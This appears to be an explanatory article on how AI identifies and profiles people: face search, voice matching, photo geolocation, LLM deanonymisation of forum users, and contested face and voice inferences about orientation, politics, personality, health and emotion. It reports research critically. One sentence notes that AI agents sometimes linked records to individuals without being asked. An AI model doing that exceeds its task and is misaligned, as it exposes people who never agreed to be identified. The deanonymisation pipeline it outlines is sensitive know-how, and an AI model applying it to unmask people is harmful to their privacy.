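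Meta has since built face recognition for its own glasses but has not released it. In June 2026, WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the glasses' companion app. Parts of it had been there since January (Horne, 2026: *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The inactive feature was designed to compute an embedding from a face in view and compare it with others stored on the phone (SmarterArticles, 2026: *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses*). Meta called the work "purely exploratory" and said it had made no final decision. A day after WIRED's report, it removed the code from the app, which was on some 50 million phones (Constantin, 2026: *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*), but it could still bring the feature back.

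How intrusive such a feature would be depends mostly on whose faces the phone stores. If it stored only the faces of the wearer's friends, it could name only them. A small list also reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. With 1,000 stored faces and a false match rate of one in a million, each stranger has a one in 1,000 chance of being mistaken for someone on the list. A wearer who passes 5,000 strangers in a day at a busy station would therefore get about five false matches.

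Years ago, other companies shipped glasses or clip-on cameras that matched faces against small lists. OrCam sold blind people a device that attaches to ordinary glasses and announces faces the wearer has stored. In 2018, railway police in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used glasses from the company LLVision to compare travellers' faces with a list of about 10,000 suspects.

The main warning for bystanders is a small light that turns on when Meta's glasses record. Horne notes that people have learned to disable it physically, and a bystander who sees the light still can't tell whether the wearer is filming the street or looking up a name.

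### Naming a voice

Speaker identification works like face search, with embeddings of voices instead of faces, but it is much worse at finding one person among millions. The network that scored VALL-E's clones has error rates of 0.4% to 1%, so using it to search a million other voices would return between 4,000 and 10,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would miss the right speaker more often, especially on poor phone lines.

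The technique is more useful with a short list of possible speakers. In 2019, The Intercept reported that American prisons had collected the voice embeddings of hundreds of thousands of prisoners, partly to check who was speaking on monitored calls. An abusive former partner could compare an anonymous podcast with recordings of one particular person. No public search engine for voices has become as well known as PimEyes. The grandmother who talks off camera in the birthday video is probably easier to identify from her words than from her voice, since software can transcribe a mention of her street or parish church.

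### Locating a photo from its background

Phones often record coordinates inside a photo file, but large social networks usually remove them before publishing the picture. AI models can still estimate the location from the picture itself. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed which clues the models used. The models often used building styles and vegetation, along with street signs, licence plates and even the design of rubbish bins.

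Researchers took 500 photographs with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. They asked AI models and 268 people without special training to give an address, and counted how many guesses fell within 564 metres of the correct location, the distance California's privacy law uses to define "precise geolocation".

| | Photos answered | Median error when answered | Within 564 m, out of all photos |
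|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o has the smallest error only because it answered so few questions, presumably the easy ones. The last column is a fairer comparison, and there the best models did about three times as well as the untrained people. An error of 4 kilometres is small enough to identify a district but not a particular home. Pictures of homes were harder to locate than portraits taken elsewhere, and pictures where the location was visible only in a reflection were the hardest. But the researchers deliberately included features such as house numbers, so a typical holiday photo may be safer than their results suggest.

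AI models locate some photos much more accurately than others. In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), one model had a median error of 2.2 kilometres on 300 images but a mean error of 212.7 kilometres, because it misplaced some images by hundreds of kilometres or more. Accuracy also depends on which collection of images is tested. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60% of the images in one collection within a kilometre, but only 12.5% in another.

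To compare models with skilled people, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, used GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a street somewhere in the world and mark its position on a map. The researchers gave 23 models 42 rounds from the finals of its world championship. The game awards points according to a formula that players have worked out:

points = 5000 × e^(−10d / 14,917)

Here, d is the error in kilometres. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 kilometres.

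The finalists and the models worked under different conditions. The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models could take up to 40 steps to turn and move around but had to give coordinates without a map or the internet. Taking the better of two finalists also favors the humans. Nearly half of all the models' attempts scored zero, mostly because the model gave no answer, although any guess would have earned points. The test also did not include the strongest models available by December 2026. Champions still outperformed the models tested, but few people who want to find a stranger's home have that level of skill.

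Leading models did better than ordinary players in *GeoAgent* (2026). Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience played 380 rounds, and their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres. The volunteers' results varied too much for the size of the models' lead to mean much, but the lead is consistent with the Californian results.

### What writing gives away

People's writing can identify them even when they leave out their names. In an early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each writer, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one example, the clue to location was a complaint about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual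 manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The researchers estimated that the model did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times faster.

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can make such inferences about their users. For *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) had 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan ask for a profile based on their past chats. The users scored 72% of the inferences from one version of GPT-5.2 at 5 or 6 out of 6. The model often declined to guess their sex or place of origin, but it described the personality and values of all 15. The sample is tiny, and people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves, so the personality ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

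A list of traits becomes more dangerous when someone can use it to find a person's name. In 2006, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed they could match anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public reviews, but their method needed data in neat tables. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports doing something similar with ordinary posts.

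Their first experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

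For larger searches, they built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facts about the writer from the posts, such as jobs and interests.
2. The system turns each summary into an embedding and finds the most similar profiles.
3. A more capable model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. The system gives each answer a confidence score and keeps only those above a threshold.

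The system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the ones that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts. The older Netflix method, adapted to this task, found 0.1%. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the detailed comparison in the third step.

People who write more are much easier to identify. The researchers matched Reddit users by their film discussions alone, and 90% of their matches were correct. They found 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts mentioned one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose posts had ten or more in common.

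These tests probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a LinkedIn page to a forum account isn't trying to hide, and may have written more freely as a result. The main experiments also assumed that every person searched for had a matching account. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens otherwise. If π is the share of people who have a match, the share of correct answers is

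precision = π × T / (π × T + π × M + (1 − π) × F)

Suppose a system correctly identifies 50% of the people who have a match, gives 1% of them a wrong match, and names somebody for 1% of the people who have no match. If everyone has a match, 98% of its answers are right. If only one person in 100 has a match, just 33% are right, because the wrong answers about the other 99 outnumber the correct ones. Face search has the same problem with people who aren't in the database. A stricter threshold helps. The researchers calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, a version of their system could identify about 9% of the people who have a match while keeping 90% of its answers right.

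In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix data and found that AI agents identified 79.2% of people from very few clues, compared with 56.0% for the older method. In a separate test, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked.

For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The five best AI set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without web search, some models still identified the person in 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Removing the names of places and organisations as well gave little extra protection. In a sample of interviews that at least one model had already solved, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% after this removal.

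The same researchers also examined 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, and verified only 43 identifications, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, since nobody could check the matches against a list of names. But 3.4% is still a better guide than 48% to the risk for an average person because, unlike most people, those in the artificial interviews had all described themselves publicly on Reddit and had web pages about their work.

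### What AI changes for the searcher

A patient investigator could do much of this before AI, for example by recognising a church tower in a photograph or guessing from a forum post which hospital the writer worked in. Lermen and colleagues say that models analysing text rely on clues a skilled person would also notice, but lower the cost of doing so.

That still changes who is at risk. If an investigator needs two hours per account, checking 10,000 accounts takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. An AI agent could check them all for $10,000 to $40,000, at $1 to $4 per account. Investigating most anonymous people was never worth the time, which protected them more than their pseudonyms did. A jealous acquaintance who lacks the skill to search can now also pay a few dollars for one attempt.

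Face search not only lowers the cost of identifying strangers but also compares faces on a scale no person could manage. Looking at 50 million faces for one second each would take about 19 months without sleep, and nobody could remember them all. Before face search, a photograph of a stranger usually didn't help identify the person unless someone recognised them.

### The uses that defenders cite

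The strongest examples in favour of face search come from police work. Sarah Jones, Britain's policing minister, called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. In 2019, an American federal investigator had pictures of a man abusing a child but no name. A Clearview search found the man in the background of someone else's Instagram photograph from a trade show, which led to his arrest. Face search has also helped defendants. In Florida in 2022, lawyers for Andrew Conlyn, who was accused of causing a fatal car crash, used Clearview to find a witness. The witness confirmed that Conlyn had been the passenger, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

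Private people also have reasons to use face recognition. Victims of image abuse can search for their own faces to find pictures they want removed, and devices such as OrCam's help blind people know who is in the room. Journalists use the backgrounds of videos to check whether war footage was filmed where its sender says it was. These methods can also help investigators find the room where a child was abused, or link a harasser's multiple accounts.

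Many of these benefits don't require letting everyone identify anyone. A blind person's device can recognize friends who have agreed to have their faces stored, and a police force can record who searched for whom and why. The audit in Evansville found personal searches because such records existed. PimEyes is harder to defend on these grounds, because a victim looking for her own pictures runs the same search as a stalker who has her photograph. A reliable check that the user is the person in the picture would separate the two, but such checks have become difficult to build, as Reality Defender showed when it defeated the face check in OpenAI's Sora app.

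## Inferring health, character and orientation from a face or voice

People can also use software to infer facts about someone that no web page records, such as an illness, a political view or a sexual orientation. In published studies, some of these inferences are much more accurate than chance. It is less clear whether they would work on someone in a family video, because classifiers often rely on cues that have little to do with the face or voice.

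### How a classifier learns a trait

Researchers start with recordings of people whose trait they already know, usually from a questionnaire, a dating profile or a diagnosis. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, often of the same kind that face search uses. The researchers then fit a formula that gives every number in the embedding a weight:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)))

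Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding. Training adjusts the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b until people with the trait tend to score near 1 and people without it near 0. The researchers then test the formula on people not used in training.

If a system predicts a trait accurately in tests, something in the photos or voice recordings correlates with that trait, but the result doesn't show what it is. It could be the body itself, such as the width of a jaw or a tremor in the vocal folds, or self-presentation, such as grooming, pose, smiling and accent. It could also be a flaw in the dataset, where the data from the two groups differ only because of how they were collected. A bodily cue would be present wherever the person is recorded, whereas self-presentation changes with the occasion, and a flaw in the dataset doesn't help predict the trait outside the study.

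For *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) gathered photographs of cancer patients and took the faces of people without cancer from a separate public collection. They matched the groups by age and sex and removed the backgrounds, but a network could still learn to tell the two collections apart by their cameras or lighting. It would then score well without having learned anything about cancer.

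In a British study, Coppock and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could detect COVID-19 from coughs, using recordings from 67,842 people who had taken a COVID-19 test. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.85, but this fell to 0.62 when they compared infected and uninfected people with similar symptoms, ages and other characteristics. It had mostly learned to detect who had symptoms, which the researchers could have asked participants directly.

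### Sexual orientation in dating photos

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a neural network could judge people's sexual orientation from photographs better than human judges. They used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website, all of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight. Their classifier used embeddings from an existing face recognition network. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it correctly picked the gay person in 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women.

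Wang and Kosinski thought face shape explained part of this. Among the people their classifier rated most likely to be gay, men had narrower jaws and longer noses, and women had larger jaws. The researchers linked these differences to a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the face.

Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov noticed simpler differences between the same averaged faces, in eyeshadow, glasses and beards. For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. When one of two women is a lesbian, picking the one who doesn't wear eyeshadow, or tossing a coin if both or neither do, is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions about things like hair length and lipstick raised this to 70%, almost the same as the classifier's 71%.

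They also suggested that the jaws looked different because straight men tend to photograph themselves from below. A camera held low makes the chin look bigger and the nose shorter.

The survey shows that self-presentation could account for the result in women, but not that the network relied on it. The essay gives no matching figure for men, for whom the network did better. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) tested several of these ideas on 20,910 new dating-site photographs of people from many countries.

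| Classifier | Photos per person | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges in their study | 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner | 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner, photos shrunk to 25 pixels | 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The most telling result is in the last row. A picture of five by five pixels was nearly as informative as the full photograph, although it shows no jaw or nose, only patches of colour and brightness. The outline of the face was among the best clues in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's. This counts against the hormone theory, since bone structure should matter in both datasets. But Leuner's thesis doesn't fully support the critics either. Head angle had only a weak connection with orientation, and the classifier did about as well on men after Leuner balanced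 the groups for beards or for glasses.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered the faces in photographs until only a thin border of background remained. The border alone still predicted sexual orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of red, green and blue in a photograph.

In an *Author Note* last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang replied that their classifier had also worked on Facebook pictures, so dating photos were not unusually revealing. They added that human judges had done no better on the dating photos than earlier judges had on standardised laboratory ones. But people choose their Facebook pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people identified gay men from Facebook photos 58% of the time, but only 52% of the time when friends had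 posted the pictures.

The original data are also disputed. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) published an anonymous reanalysis of the files Wang and Kosinski had posted. After shuffling the records and repeating the published selection procedure, the critics got AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not run the code, and a mistake in the reanalysis, such as separating people from their own face data during the shuffle, would also push the result towards 0.5. Leuner's replication used different photographs, so the dispute doesn't affect it.

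The photographs people choose for a dating profile probably contain some information about their sexual orientation, but the evidence that the face alone does is weak. This may be little comfort to someone whose profile picture is already public, but it is an important reason to doubt claims that a street camera could infer orientation.

Commercial chatbots now mostly decline to make such guesses. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave 150 faces to one model from Google and one from OpenAI and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused. They also refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

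The same models were far more likely to comply when asked to edit a face to "look gay" or "look straight". Google's model almost always did so, while OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the collection of faces. A separate classifier could tell the "gay" and "straight" versions apart with 83% to 88% accuracy. All the original faces were AI-generated and had no orientation to detect, so the classifier scored as well as Wang and Kosinski's by recognising stereotypes that the image models had added.

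### Political views

Kosinski (2021) next applied the method to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, using a far larger sample of profile pictures from 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. The software sorted 72% of liberal–conservative pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for human judges in earlier research. When both people in a pair had the same age, gender and ethnicity, the figure was still close to 70%. A random crowd would be harder to sort, because Kosinski left out the roughly half of the dating site's users who had called themselves centrist, undecided or something else.

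The likely causes that Kosinski could measure explained little of the accuracy. Predictions from head angle alone were 58% accurate, those from facial expression alone 57%, and those from a combination that also included glasses and beards 59%.

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, found by accident that clothing may contribute to such predictions. They trained a network on photographs of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections and made heat maps of the areas that most influenced its output. For men, these areas included shirt collars, which the usual cropping had left in the picture. Tighter cropping cut the network's accuracy from 65% to 61%. Its remaining predictive power was associated with smiling, among other things, and it tended to classify happier faces as more right-wing.

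Kosinski later ran the kind of experiment that critics had asked for. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people at an American university under strict conditions. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, shaved, pulled back their hair, and looked straight into the camera with relaxed faces.

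The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with participants' political scores, after the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity. On this scale, 0 means no predictive power and 1 means perfect prediction. The predictions accounted for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the differences in people's scores. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21. The same model's correlation was only about 0.13 on pictures of politicians.

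This is the best evidence that a face without styling carries any political information. But it doesn't isolate bone structure, because years of smiling, sun or smoking also leave marks, as noted in the paper. The effect is too small to be useful for judging an individual, though a campaign choosing which of a million people to send an advert to might find it useful.

### Personality, pay and LinkedIn photos

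Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on 31,367 photographs of 12,447 volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. Several of the researchers worked for companies, including BestFitMe. The correlations between predicted and self-reported scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, so the predictions accounted for 2% to 13% of the variation in self-reported personality.

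In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues applied an updated version of that software to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with American business degrees. They divided the graduates into fifths by how "desirable" their predicted personality was. In their first job after graduating, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and the gap for women was 11.8%. Adjusting for attractiveness, race, business school and features of the photograph reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women.

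These figures are less reliable than they look because the pay data are estimates. A company calculated them from details such as job title, employer and location, and nobody checked what the graduates were actually paid. The definition of "desirable" is also circular, because the researchers gave each trait the weight that best predicted the outcome. A desirable personality here means one whose owners tend to be paid more.

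A deeper problem is that the link between faces and pay may reflect how employers react to faces, not personality. If employers favour people who look confident, software trained to find "extraversion" in a photograph may just be identifying the people they favour. The adjustment for attractiveness removes only part of this effect. A company that used the software to choose applicants would then be automating an existing prejudice under the name of a personality test.

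Guenzel and colleagues don't recommend that. In a 2026 version of the paper, they report that people earn more when their predicted traits suit their occupation, but say that the growing use of such tools in screening raises concerns about discrimination and autonomy. Gizmodo called the work AI phrenology, after the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

Other researchers avoid part of the problem by predicting impressions. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) describes software that estimates which personality a face suggests to other people. The paper warns against using the results for high-stakes decisions, because people's impressions of someone's personality can be wrong.

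### Age and illness in a face

Inferring health is more promising, because illness and ageing change the body. In 2025, researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham introduced FaceAge, a neural network that estimates how old a face looks. According to *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a 2026 review, its developers trained it on 58,851 healthy people and tested it on 4,906 patients with cancer. *Skin aging*, another review, reports that the patients looked on average 4.79 years older than they were, and that looking older was associated with shorter survival.

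The link with survival is the stronger finding because it rests on comparisons between patients. Comparing patients with healthy people risks the same fault as in the earlier cancer study, since many of the healthy faces came from collections of film stars and other well-known people, whose portraits may flatter them. In a test with patients receiving palliative care, adding FaceAge to the information doctors used raised the AUC of their survival predictions from 0.74 to 0.80.

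A selfie is still not a medical test. *Skin aging* puts the typical error of one well-known age estimator at about four years even on carefully selected pictures, so an estimate five years above a person's real age may just be an error. A 2026 study of lung cancer patients, *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, notes that its face-age model is mainly suited to people over 60 and that the study did not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures. Such software could therefore mistake sun damage for illness, or miss illness in someone who has had cosmetic surgery.

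A hospital uses these estimates alongside a patient's other records. A life insurer that saw only a photograph could still profit from them, because insurers price groups and can tolerate many individual errors, but the gardener would pay a higher premium because of the error.

### Emotion in facial expressions

Emotion recognition software usually labels a face with an emotion such as anger, fear or happiness. It is based on the idea that each emotion has its own expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, examined that idea in a review of more than 1,000 studies. The review looked at, among other things, whether people reliably make a given expression when they feel the emotion, and whether they make it only then.

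Studies have mostly found that facial expressions are not a reliable guide to emotion. On average, adults in the studies scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry. That is more than chance, but a detector that looks for scowls would still miss most angry people. It would also wrongly flag many people who were concentrating or confused, or who had a stomach ache.

Later work has not supported the simple idea that people's faces show what they feel. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled laboratory studies and found that people who felt an emotion showed the full predicted expression only about 13% of the time, and part of it about 23% of the time. However, Cowen and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that certain expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world, such as at weddings or during fireworks. That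 is good evidence that expressions aren't random, but it links them to situations rather than feelings, and a person at a wedding may not be happy about it.

Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from general sale in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. Rasmussen and colleagues had used Microsoft's software in their Danish study. They mention an earlier check in which the software recognised happy and neutral faces very well but disgust and fear very badly.

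### What a voice carries

*Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* (Kröger, Lutz and Raschke, 2020) lists what researchers have tried to infer from recorded speech, including age, gender, personality, emotion, geographical origin, drunkenness, sleepiness, and physical and mental illness. Researchers have had some success with each, but that doesn't mean any phone call reveals all of them.

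Speech contains several kinds of clues. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, typically about 120 times a second in men and 200 in women. Speed and pauses can change with tiredness, depression or dementia. Breathing and coughing can be audible between words. Word choice can hint at education, home region or failing memory, and software can analyse it from a transcript alone.

Some measurements are simple to calculate. One called jitter captures how unsteadily the vocal folds vibrate:

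jitter = average difference between neighbouring vibrations / average length of a vibration

If three vibrations in a row last 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 thousandths of a second, the differences between consecutive vibrations are 0.1 and 0.2. The average difference, 0.15, divided by the average length, 5.0, gives 3%. A healthy voice holding a steady vowel usually stays around 1% or lower, but a cold or a cheap microphone can also raise the figure.

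### Illness, age and emotion in speech

Parkinson's disease weakens control of the muscles used in speaking, and voices often become quieter, flatter and breathier. Many early studies reported detecting the disease from voice recordings with well over 90% accuracy. One popular dataset contained 195 recordings of 31 people, 23 of whom had the disease. If a researcher splits the recordings at random, recordings of the same people end up in both the training and test data, and the software can do well by recognising speakers whose diagnoses were in the training data. Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this problem, which they called identity confounding, with data collected on phones.

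More careful tests give lower but still impressive results. Adnan and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,306 people, 392 of them with Parkinson's, reading a sentence that contains every letter of the alphabet. Their model's AUC for detecting the disease was 0.89 on people held out of the training. It dropped to 0.82 and 0.78 on two datasets from other clinical settings, and to 0.77 on spontaneous speech. The last figure is the most relevant to the grandmother in the birthday video, because she is chatting rather than reading aloud.

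One of the largest studies of voice screening for depression came from Kintsugi, a company that developed software for it. Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested the software on about 4,500 people, each of whom had supplied at least 25 seconds of speech. It flagged 71% of those whose answers to a standard questionnaire indicated moderate or severe depression, and cleared 74% of the others. These figures measure agreement with the questionnaire, which is itself a screening tool, rather than with a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

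Smaller depression studies have had worse problems. Burdisso and colleagues (2024) found that, on a widely used set of interview transcripts, models could identify depression very well using only the interviewer's words. The interviewer asked certain follow-up questions mainly when participants had mentioned mental health problems. The researchers deliberately exploited this shortcut and got one of the best scores reported on the dataset.

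Software can estimate age from a voice, but only roughly. Burkhardt and colleagues (2023) reported average errors of between 7 and 11 years, depending on the dataset. That is accurate enough to tell a child from a pensioner, but not a 40-year-old from a 48-year-old.

Emotion is even harder to infer. In a 2024 competition that used podcast recordings, the winning system chose the correct one of eight emotions about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Human listeners had agreed on the correct answers, and nobody asked the speakers how they felt, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the software could match listeners' judgments.

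### Audio language models

Until recently, each of these inferences needed its own trained classifier. With audio language models, which are chatbots that accept sound as input, someone can upload a recording and ask. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 such models on eight private attributes. The models identified gender correctly about 93% of the time, and some did well on more complex social traits. Most of the models that anyone can download almost never refused. When given a written transcript instead of the sound, the models did worse than random guessing, so they had been using the voice rather than the speaker's words.

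*The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) paired an audio model with a text model and found that together they inferred more than other methods did. Some of its test material came from television dramas, which may have inflated the results, because actors play types and casting directors choose voices that suit the characters.

*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) found that a system with several recordings of each speaker inferred gender almost perfectly. It did much worse on all other attributes, but still better than guessing. Combining these rough inferences can still narrow down who is speaking. The combination of inferred attributes was unique for 31.9% of the speakers in the study, compared with 38.9% for their true attributes. Those shares would be smaller in a city of a million people, but someone trying to identify a speaker may only need to choose among the members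 of a club.

### Why most positive results can be wrong

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants for a trait that 5% of them have. The test flags 80% of the people with the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the people without it (its specificity).

| | Has the trait | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

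Only 40 of the 230 flagged people have the trait, or about 17%. In general, if p is the base rate (the share of people who have the trait),

share of positives that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, the share of applicants who have the trait. If half had it, as in many research datasets, 80% of the positives would be right. With Kintsugi's figures and a group in which one person in ten is depressed, about 23% would be right. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) criticised orientation studies for stripping a social phenomenon of its context in the name of precision. Testing on neat pairs leaves out some of that context, including the base rate.

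Kosinski and Wang have a fair answer to part of this. Someone who wants to find gay men can look only at the highest scores instead of flagging everybody above a fixed threshold. In their example, a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 scores 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Nine of the ten men with the highest scores are gay, as are 47 of the top 100, compared with seven in a random hundred.

That AUC required five photographs of each man. With one photograph and an AUC of 0.81, the top hundred would include only about 30 gay men, assuming that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Both figures also assume that the men present themselves as openly as users of an American dating site, which men in a country that punishes homosexuality have good reason not to do. Still, a police force willing to wrongly identify about 70 men in 100 could use such a list.

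So these tools can harm people even when they're inaccurate. In the employer example, 40 people lose control over a fact they had chosen not to share, and 190 others get a false label they can't easily disprove because nobody tells them about it. More accurate software would mislabel fewer people, but it would also expose more of those who had chosen not to share.

### Where companies and schools have used it

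Hiring is the best-documented use of these inferences. HireVue, an American company whose software assesses recorded job interviews, once claimed that these assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality, according to slides by Guenzel and colleagues. In January 2021, after a complaint to the FTC, HireVue said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because this added too little to justify the concern, but it continued to score what applicants said.

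Journalists who tested similar products got questionable results. In 2021, the Bavarian public broadcaster BR had an actress record interviews for software from the Munich company Retorio. Her personality scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf, and when there was a bookshelf behind her. The same year, a reporter for MIT Technology Review answered questions from an English-language hiring tool called MyInterview by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. The tool transcribed the German as English nonsense and rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist at the company said the tool had inferred personality traits from her intonation.

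In call centres, the software analyses the voices of both customers and staff. The American insurer MetLife used a program called Cogito that alerted staff during a call when a customer sounded upset or when they themselves sounded tired. In Hungary, Budapest Bank ran recorded calls through software that estimated customers' emotions, and used the results to decide whom to call back first. The bank told callers only that it recorded calls. The practice became public because the country's data protection authority investigated the bank and fined it in 2022.

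There is less evidence from insurance. In 2021, the insurer Lemonade boasted on Twitter that its AI picked up non-verbal signs of fraud in the videos customers send with their claims. After an outcry, it deleted the posts and said it had meant only face recognition, which it used to catch people claiming under several names. Another American company, Lapetus Solutions, has offered life insurers estimates of life expectancy based on a selfie, but it is not publicly known how many policies these estimates have affected.

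In 2018, a high school in Hangzhou, China, installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds. The system sorted their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and surprised, so that teachers could see who was paying attention. Going by Barrett's review, a pupil who scowled over a hard sum could easily have been recorded as angry.

Patents are much weaker evidence than any of these cases, although news reports often treat them alike. Amazon received one in 2018 for a voice assistant that could detect a user's cough or sore throat and offer to sell them cough drops. Spotify received one in 2021 for choosing music based on the emotion, age or accent inferred from a listener's voice. Spotify said it had never put the idea into a product and had no plans to.

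## Whether people and software can tell fakes from real recordings

Software classifiers can estimate whether a recording is fake. They do well on the kinds of fakes in their training data but often fail on newer ones. People who rely on their own eyes and ears do only slightly better than chance in many tests.

### How well people do

In a typical experiment, people see or hear a mix of real and AI-made items and label each one. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

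| Medium | Results pooled | Correct answers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38–83% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 48–67% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42–65% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37–66% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 49–62% |

Every range includes 50%, so the researchers describe the performance as chance level. That description is a little strong for audio, because eight results are too few to tell whether people have real skill or none. The review included only studies that used high-quality fakes, but none of them is newer than 2024.

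Overall accuracy can hide how few fakes people catch. If half the images in a test are fake, someone who calls everything real gets half the answers right and catches no fakes. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), people correctly identified about 70% of real celebrity photographs but only about 32% of the fakes made with ChatGPT, so their overall score was close to 50%.

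*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of video, used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips of one person speaking. They caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips as real. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made with face-swapping and face-animation methods.

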